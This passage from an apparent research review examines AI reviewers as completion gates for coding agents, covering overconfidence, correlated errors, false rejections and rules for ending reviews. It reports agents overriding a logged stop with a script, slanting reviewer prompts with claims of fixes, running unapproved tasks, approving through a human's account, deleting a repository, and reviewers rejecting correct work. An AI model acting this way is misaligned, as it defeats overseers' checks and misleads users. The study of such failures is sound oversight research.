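A fresh reviewer doesn't see the history of the run, but it has the same training and abilities as the agent, so it may miss the same errors. It can also be too confident in work that looks good, or object to work that is fine.

### How confident are fresh reviewers in work that fails?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate the probability that a coding agent using the same model would solve a task. They used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large software changes.

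| Time of the estimate | What the estimator sees |
|---|---|
| Before the work | The task and the original code |
| During the work | The run so far, after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps |
| After the work | The task, the agent's patch and the changed code |
| After the work, looking for bugs | The same, with an instruction to find faults first |

The estimator that judges the finished patch is a context-free reviewer. It can read and search the files but, unlike Zhang and colleagues' critics, it can't run tests.

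These reviewers were far too confident. On average, GPT gave its patches a 73% chance of success, but only 35% worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini, and 61% and 27% for Claude.

Estimates are well *calibrated* if things rated at 70% happen 70% of the time. They have good *discrimination* if successes get higher estimates than failures.

| Reviewer | Estimate for the 3 correct patches | Estimate for the 7 wrong patches | Calibration error | Discrimination |
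|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 0.61 | 1 |

Reviewer A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a user find the three correct patches. Reviewer B is badly calibrated, because none of the patches it rates at 85% work. Yet a user who accepts only patches that B rates above 90% makes no mistakes. The calibration error is the average gap between the estimates and the actual success rate across groups of patches with similar estimates. For B it is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.61. The discrimination score is the probability that a correct patch gets a higher estimate than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

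A completion gate needs discrimination most, because it has to accept some work and reject the rest. The three models had little of it.

| Model | Calibration error before | After | After, looking for bugs | Discrimination before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
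| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In Kaddour and colleagues' results, only GPT's estimates were less well calibrated after the work than before it, although the paper states this as a general finding. Claude's calibration hardly changed, and Gemini's improved because its estimates before the work averaged 99%. Discrimination was lower after the work for all three models, but with 100 tasks these differences could be chance. It is safer to conclude that seeing the finished patch didn't noticeably help. In Khullar and colleagues' coding test, models in a new context separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, so how well a reviewer does probably depends a lot on how hard the errors are to see.

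One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of the setting would be hard to find. The reviewer that saw the patch found its logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task difficult. Withholding the history can't prevent this, because the reviewer still has to see the patch.

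The estimates made during the work don't fit well with the idea of narrative momentum. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and the other two models also became less confident. So a longer history made these readers more doubtful, although they were judging unfinished runs. Their growing doubt didn't help predict failure, since confidence fell about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed.

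Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether the models were overconfident because they favour their own work. In a smaller test with 25 cases, both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches also worked more often in the main experiment. All four averages were too high, so self-preference can't be the main explanation, though it may add to the problem.

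### Does it help to tell the reviewer to look for bugs?

Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their average estimates by 13 to 15 points, but the estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high. In one case, an agent wrote a patch that was supposed to make a library website return a new type of book identifier, but the patch failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

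A reviewer can become better calibrated just by lowering every estimate, without getting better at finding errors. GPT seems to have done this, because its estimates fell by 11 points for correct patches and 12 for wrong ones. Rescaling its original estimates with a simple formula improved calibration much more, leaving a calibration error of 0.01. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for correct patches and 16 for wrong ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops for wrong patches suggest that both models found real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant.

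The reviewers looking for bugs also took almost twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. Some of the benefit may come from the extra reading.

### Do two instances of one model make the same mistakes?

Suppose an agent and its reviewer each misread a requirement in 10% of tasks. If their mistakes are independent, both misread it in only 1% of tasks. If they misread it in the same tasks, the review catches none of these mistakes, and the wrong work gets through in all 10%. Researchers call mistakes that coincide more often than chance would predict *correlated errors*.

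*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family is close to the second case if it sees only the code, because it has similar training and nothing else to check the code against. A final reviewer also has the task, but it may misread the task in the same way the agent did.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) looked for shared mistakes by having agents try to write the same program 69 times, using 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers then ran each of the 48 programs that passed an entry test on a million more inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

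The main cause was a geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that covers them. A reviewer who made the same mistake would get the same wrong answer and approve the program.

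Shared failures occur across many kinds of problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared solutions to 224 programming problems by twelve models, most of them small or fairly old. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of solutions failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On unusual inputs, such as the largest value allowed, 72% did.

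The researchers then took the majority result of three programs. This achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when all three programs came from one model, and 44% when they came from different models. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so a new prompt may do little to make a second instance independent.

Even models from different companies share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become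 more similar as models become more accurate, which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve.

Some of this agreement comes from questions with one especially attractive wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often for this reason. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

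These studies mostly concern writing code or answering questions, but a model may recognize a mistake that it failed to avoid. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a formal method had proved insecure, and they recognized 70 as vulnerable. However, every program was insecure, so the test doesn't show how often the models would flag a safe one as vulnerable.

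*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on reviewers. It found that models too readily accept wrong solutions from themselves or from other models in their family. Strong reasoning models gained most from a checker in a different family.

### Does a reviewer from a different model find more?

Song tested this on the 30 artifacts from the Cross-Context Review experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the artifacts, which contain 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed every artifact three times with the original request and three times without it. Song combined these 540 reviews with 360 earlier ones by Opus, but regards the records of the earlier reviews as unverified. The table covers the fresh reviewers from all four models. F1 combines precision and recall.

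| Reviewer | Precision with request | Recall with request | F1 with request | F1 with artifact only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 27.0% |

Song compared every condition with Opus reviewing only the artifact, and no other model scored significantly higher than that baseline. When reviewers had the request, as a final reviewer normally does, GPT-5.4 scored 8.5 points above Opus, but Song didn't test whether that difference was significant. Gemini Flash, also a different model from Opus, did no better than Opus, so the reviewer's ability may matter more than its independence.

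Different models found partly different errors. In the first run, where reviewers saw only the artifact, one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Opus reviews found 64 (p = 0.006). Across other combinations of runs, even the worst mixed pair found 44.7% of the errors, slightly more than the best Opus pair (42.7%). But much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 artifacts where Song could compare them, a mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, but the difference wasn't significant.

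The Opus results in all these comparisons come from the unverified records. Song also repeated the comparison with older models, using public data from another benchmark, and found no clear advantage to mixing the models.

A different model also raises false alarms of its own. About 9% of the findings that matched no planted error seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of those claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist. A reviewer trained before a product came out could reject a correct statement about it. Looking up the product would settle such a claim.

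### How often does a reviewer reject correct work?

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short programming tasks, each with a correct or faulty solution. The models had to decide by reading alone whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. The table shows the share of correct solutions that two of the models rejected on two task sets, HumanEval and MBPP.

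| Model and tasks | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |

The longest prompt produced the most false alarms, perhaps because asking for a fix implies that something needs fixing. With that prompt, the models rejected much more good work but also approved faulty code less often. On HumanEval, Claude's false approval rate fell from 2.4% to 0.6%.

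Across the five models, 48% of the false rejections were based on a supposed mistake in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. Another 14% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Some rejections may have been reasonable, because a short description can allow several interpretations and the benchmark accepts only one.

Newer reviewers seem to do much better. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models rejected software patches in 232 reviews, and 27 of those patches counted as correct, so the rejections had a precision of about 88%. Of those 27 reviews, 18 named a real defect that the official fix also has, five named a real defect outside the scope of the task, and only one described a defect that doesn't occur.

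Precision, the share of rejections that are justified, also depends on how often the agent is right, and for the same reviewer it falls as the agent improves. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of wrong work and 10% of correct work. If half of 1,000 results are wrong, it rejects 400 wrong ones and 50 correct ones, so 89% of its rejections are justified. If only 100 are wrong, it rejects 80 wrong ones and 90 correct ones, so 47% are justified.

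### Which objections should keep a run open?

A reviewer's finding can be correct without justifying more work. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs found by coding agents with the bugs that software maintainers later fixed. About 7% of the agents' findings matched a fix, but a panel of language models judged 85% of the findings to be valid bugs. By the study's estimate, more than two thirds of the valid bugs would stay unfixed for at least ten years at the maintainers' current pace. An agent that had to fix everything its reviewer found could spend a long time on faults that maintainers don't consider urgent.

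A reviewer's errors depend partly on how its job is worded. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that review agents told to find every hidden issue can bury the useful findings among spurious ones. A final reviewer should instead have to name the requirement that the work violates, and it can report other faults without blocking completion.

A reviewer without the history may also object to a deliberate choice, such as avoiding a library that crashes. The agent can answer with the error message, and the reviewer can run the library to confirm the crash.

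Jin and Chen recommend that a reviewer support each objection with the exact requirement and an input that produces the wrong output. They also built a filter that tests objections. When the reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs the tests on both versions. If both pass and give the same results, or only the original passes, the filter overrules the rejection. If only the fixed version passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the reviewer gets the failed tests and tries again.

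In new runs with the longest prompt, the filter reduced Claude's false rejections from 46.0% to 8.7% on HumanEval and from 61.2% to 27.2% on MBPP. False approvals rose from 1.9% to 3.1% on HumanEval and from 5.3% to 5.6% on MBPP. But the filter used the benchmark's official tests as well as tests written by GPT-4o. A harness in ordinary use has no official tests for a new task, so the filter would probably work less well there.

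Tests can be wrong too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in one set of automatic checks. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer. The error was in the reference, which used a scaling factor that the specification never defined. When a test and a reviewer disagree, someone has to check the requirement to see which is right.

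Some requirements have no test. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at reviews of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Three AI reviewers with access to the whole project raised only 1.3%, 3.2% and 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers raised. They did somewhat better at noticing outdated instructions (6% to 7%), which a reviewer can check against the project. The other concerns often depended on knowledge that the developers had never written down. A reviewer should mark such requirements "cannot tell" and leave them to a person who has that knowledge.

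People also miss bugs that models find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on bugs in proposed code changes. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change went in, and people discovered the other half only later. The five highest-ranked findings from Claude Opus 5 included 79.6% of the bugs caught before and 64.2% of those discovered later. The agents did worse on large industrial projects. The strongest systems in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found only about a third of a different set of bugs, so a detection rate measured on one collection of code may not apply to another.

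## How many reviews are enough, and who decides that the task is done?

A reviewer that misses some defects and reports some that don't exist can still make a completion claim more trustworthy, as long as it approves finished work more often than unfinished work. How much it helps depends on how often the agent's claims are true to begin with. A second review helps further only if the two reviewers can make different mistakes.

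### What is a pass worth?

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, apply Bayes' rule to this question. Argus is a system for long research and programming jobs, in which an "Engineer" agent does the work and a "Reviewer" agent may check it in a new session. Let p be the share of completion claims that are true, α the chance that the reviewer approves finished work, and β the chance that it approves unfinished work. After a pass, the probability that the work is finished is

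αp / (αp + β(1 − p))

Suppose 60% of an agent's completion claims are true, and the reviewer catches half of the false ones and rejects 10% of the true ones. Then p = 0.6, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims.

| Evidence | Finished tasks that get through | Unfinished tasks that get through | Probability that the task is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim alone | 600 | 400 | 60% |
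| One pass | 540 | 200 | 73% |
| Two passes from independent reviewers | 486 | 100 | 83% |
| Two passes from reviewers that always agree | 540 | 200 | 73% |
| At least one pass from three independent reviewers | 599 | 350 | 63% |

Real pairs of reviewers fall somewhere between independence and full agreement. In Song's comparison of models, reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 together found 85 planted errors. They would have found about 96 if they had been independent.

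The last row of the table describes a harness that asks one new reviewer after another until one of them approves. If the agent argues with each reviewer and never repairs the work, most of its false claims eventually get through, so a pass is weak evidence that the task is done. To prevent this, the harness can keep each objection open until someone resolves it, even if the next reviewer doesn't repeat it.

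Requiring two passes has a cost too. It turns away 114 of the 600 finished tasks, compared with 60 for a single review.

Nobody running an ordinary harness knows α and β. Li and colleagues say that measuring them would require sending tasks to the Reviewer at random and comparing its verdicts with an outside test. Their results allow a rough upper bound on how often a first approval was right. Argus solved about 78% of 731 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, so about 160 failed the official tests. The Reviewer had declared 35 tasks blocked, and 9 of the 43 it sent back for revision still failed, so these two groups account for at most 44 of the failures. At least 117 or so must then be among the 653 tasks that the Reviewer approved at once or the Engineer approved itself. A first approval was therefore right at most about 82% of the time.

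### Does a second round make the review worse?

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) concludes that the best number of reviews is one. Claude Opus 4.6 again reviewed the 30 artifacts from the Cross-Context Review experiment, each with five planted errors. In the baseline condition, a fresh session reviewed each artifact once. In the other conditions, a second fresh session then reviewed the same artifact, unrevised. It saw the artifact alone, with follow-up questions from the first round, or with both the questions and answers to them. The answers came from an "author" session that had seen only the artifact and the questions, so it couldn't explain why the real author had made a choice.

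The table gives averages per artifact. For the two-round conditions, the counts combine the findings of both rounds.

| Condition | Planted errors found | False positives | Duplicates | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.529 | 0.376 |
| Two reviews, the second with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.591 | 0.293 |
| Two reviews, the second with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.607 | 0.303 |
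| Two reviews, the second with the artifact alone | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.620 | 0.263 |

With questions and answers, the second round raised false positives by 62% and lowered F1 by 0.073 (p < 0.001). It also found more of the planted errors, raising recall by 0.08, although Song's later paper summarizes the result as more false positives "without improving recall".

Song blames "false positive pressure", meaning that a reviewer that has already reported the easy errors will invent some when asked for new ones. For one piece of code, the second round produced seven new findings, but only one was genuine. The others included style suggestions, speculation about performance and hypothetical edge cases.

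This explanation doesn't fit the condition with the most false positives. In that condition, the second reviewer saw only the artifact and no sign of an earlier review, so it was doing another first review. The false-positive total rose because Song added the two lists together. The scoring also counts duplicates against precision, so a second reviewer lowers the score by reporting a real error that the first already found. If we ignore duplicates, the average counts give an F1 of about 0.41 for one review and 0.37 for two with questions and answers, so the gap shrinks from about 0.07 to 0.04.

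Almost half of the errors were still unfound after the first round. They were probably errors that Opus 4.6 tends to miss, in which case another review by the same model would add little. The experiment used only this model, and the condition with a fresh second review was run once, while the others were run three times.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a second round raised the agents' success rate by about three points. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues let the agent repair its work between rounds and scored the final artifact with an official test. Song left the artifact unchanged and scored the list of findings, so every false positive lowered the score.

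In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the gain from a review depends on repair. One review catches 200 unfinished tasks. If the agent repairs half of them, about the rate that Luo and colleagues found for errors exposed by agents' own checks, the number of finished tasks rises from 600 to 700. The 60 false alarms waste time, but they reduce the gain only if the agent breaks something that worked. Qwen3.7-Max did this in one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, where it had instructions to test its work. It deleted a project's repository to prepare for another test and lost the component that published the web pages. It failed the task, which it had passed without those instructions.

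Song recommends separate parallel reviews instead of further rounds. When three fresh sessions reviewed an artifact and only findings reported by at least two counted, F1 was 0.393, slightly above the 0.376 for one review. Voting is a good way to filter a list of findings, but it can be the wrong way to decide whether a task is done. If one reviewer finds an input that reproducibly makes the program fail, the task isn't done, even if the other two missed it.

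### What happens when an agent can order its own reviews?

An agent that can call a reviewer at any time may call it far too often. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, analysed the records of nine jobs they did with Claude Code, including a Fortran program, a video-analysis program and revisions of two books. Before the agent did any work, it had to write a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user had to approve each one. A main agent, the *orchestrator*, sent each document to a reviewer that had read-only tools and a fixed list of defects to look for. The orchestrator's instructions were to request one review, fix the blocking findings, pass the rest to the user, and not request another review.

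The reviewer reported a blocking finding in the first review of 15 of the 20 artifacts, including every specification and every task list. Common complaints were that a technical claim had no source or that nobody could run a test as written. The instructions described "no defect found" as the usual answer, but the reviewer gave that answer in only 5 of 111 reports.

In the three projects where Abdo and Brom could reconstruct the sequence of reviews, the orchestrator ordered 51 re-reviews, 30 of them after a report with no blocking finding. Those 30 used 49.8% of the reviewer's tokens in those projects. All but one took place in a single project, where the orchestrator once had three documents reviewed six or seven times each within two hours. The user had only told it to "carry on with the adjustments and checks".

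Still, 6 of the 30 reported a blocking problem. A rule that stopped after the first report without a blocking finding would have saved half the tokens and skipped those six reports. The earlier reviewer may have missed these problems, or the orchestrator may have introduced them when it edited the documents between reviews. Either way, the edited documents needed a new check, at least of the parts that had changed.

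The study has no independent record of which findings were real defects, so the six and the findings in the 15 first reviews may all have been false alarms. In addition, most of the reviews concerned planning documents, and only six of the 111 reports covered the stage in which agents carried out the tasks. The figures are therefore better evidence of how agents use reviewers than of how well a final review works.

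Abdo and Brom designed the workflow themselves, and Claude Code analysed logs that Claude Code had written. As a safeguard, they had separate agent sessions review the manuscript without having seen the analysis. These sessions found claims that the data didn't support, including the first interpretation of the repeated reviews.

### How does a reviewer lose its independence?

The reviewer in this workflow was supposed to receive only the document's location and the name of the stage. But the orchestrator wrote the prompts, and it added its own text to 39 of the 81 that Abdo and Brom could read. Some of this text summarized earlier findings and described them as fixed. In one case, the orchestrator resumed an old reviewer instead of starting a new one, so the reviewer still had its earlier context.

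A harness can thus have a separate reviewer with an empty context and still lose the independence that reviewer was meant to provide, because the agent under review describes its own work in the reviewer's first message. Telling the agent not to do this evidently isn't enough. Abdo and Brom suggest having an ordinary program write the reviewer's prompt, but they haven't tested this.

The program could still give the next reviewer useful information from earlier rounds, such as the previous checklist that Zhang and colleagues' critic receives, but leave out the agent's claim that it has fixed everything on the list.

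### When should the reviews stop?

A harness can combine several rules for ending the reviews.

| Rule | The reviews end when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean report | The reviewer finds nothing | Some reviewers almost always find something |
| No blocking findings | Only lesser findings remain | The reviewer may give a finding the wrong label |
| Cap on rounds | The run has used its allowance of reviews | The work may still have a known defect |
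| No progress | Further rounds produce no decision or change | An agent can keep changing the work without improving it |
| Escalation | A person decides | The person may approve without looking |
| Exemption for low-risk work | The agent's own checks pass | The agent may misjudge the risk |

The rule that only blocking findings reopen the work is probably the best default, but it relies on the reviewer's labels. In Song's cross-model reviews, 70.0% of the findings that matched a planted error were labeled "Major" or "Critical", but so were 54.7% of the findings that matched none, although some of those may have been real defects. The label would be more reliable if every blocking finding had to include the kind of evidence Jin and Chen recommend.

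A cap on the number of reviews limits the cost if the program enforces it. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues of AI agents writing scientific software, in which loops exceeded their limits when those limits appeared only in the prompt. One loop reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30. When a run reaches its cap, the harness should report the open findings to the user and not mark the task as complete.

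Argus caps the number of rounds, limits rounds without progress, and sets a threshold for escalation. Its Reviewer can return "done", "continue" or "blocked", so a run can end without a claim of success, as happened with the 35 blocked repairs. Of the 43 repairs that the Reviewer sent back, 34 passed the official tests after another attempt, but the Reviewer later approved only 22 of those. Waiting for approval would have held up the other 12, even though they passed the tests. Some of the 43 may also have been correct before the Reviewer sent them back.

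Argus also lets the Engineer skip independent review if the task is small and low-risk and its verifier, such as a set of tests, passes. The Engineer can't skip a review that closes a project stage or that the rules for that kind of work require. The log records who approved the work, so a user can tell a self-review from an independent one. The Engineer skipped independent review in 265 of the 731 repairs. The independently reviewed repairs used 2.75 times as many input tokens on average, which suggests that the Engineer kept review for harder tasks, but part of the difference is the tokens used by the review itself.

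Skipping review makes sense when almost all of the Engineer's claims are true, because most of a reviewer's rejections would then be mistaken. But the Engineer decides whether the task is low-risk, and the harness accepts that judgment without checking it. If the Engineer misunderstands the task and writes tests based on that misunderstanding, the tests will pass, and it may skip the review that might have caught the mistake. It would be safer for the user or a fixed policy to define which tasks are exempt before the work starts.

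### Who settles a dispute between the agent and the reviewer?

If the two disagree about a fact, a test can often settle it. A debate is less reliable because it can distract the reviewer from the work. In the pilot for Song's study of repeated review, reviewers that saw the questions and answers began to criticize the answers. In one case, three of the four new findings were about the conversation rather than the artifact. Telling the reviewers to ignore the exchange reduced false positives only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

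If the disagreement is about what the user wants, neither agent has the authority to settle it. In one of Abdo and Brom's book projects, the working agent, an orchestrator, decided anyway. It had asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones, and it took an ambiguous reply as permission to replace them. It then added four tasks to a list the users had already approved. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the orchestrator had edited the tasks and sent them out for execution without asking the users or ordering another review. The users later objected and had the change reversed.

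The reviewer had labelled this finding "serious", one level below "blocking". The workflow required the orchestrator to pass such findings on to the user, but nothing enforced this. The same orchestrator also checked for undeclared file changes and was supposed to stop work if it found any. Across all the projects, orchestrators flagged such changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped in only four cases. In another case, the orchestrator logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop remained in the log, but the work continued. A completion gate therefore needs a verdict that the working agent cannot edit or ignore.

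A reviewer with the final word can cause a different problem if the task is badly framed. Li and colleagues describe a case in which Argus's planning agent prescribed a technical route and the Engineer followed it. The Reviewer then noticed a more direct way to meet the same requirement. It could reject the work or escalate, but it couldn't change the assignment, so the weaker route remained mandatory. This case comes from internal work that others can't inspect. Li and colleagues argue that any agent with contrary evidence should be able to revise a technical choice, while safety limits should stay fixed.

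That freedom shouldn't extend to the user's requirements, since an agent could then finish a task by making it easier. Argus lets its managing agent clarify the wording of a goal, but changing the objective or a precise requirement needs a confirmation that covers exactly the clauses that change.

Escalation to a person works only if the person takes each request seriously, and a harness that escalates too often can lose this human check. Six of the 11 flagged file changes were false alarms caused by a program that synchronized the folder with cloud storage. In one project, after such false alarms had stopped the work, the users told the agent to carry on without asking at each step.

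The person also has to give the approval themselves. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup where someone other than the author had to approve each software change. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under this rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.
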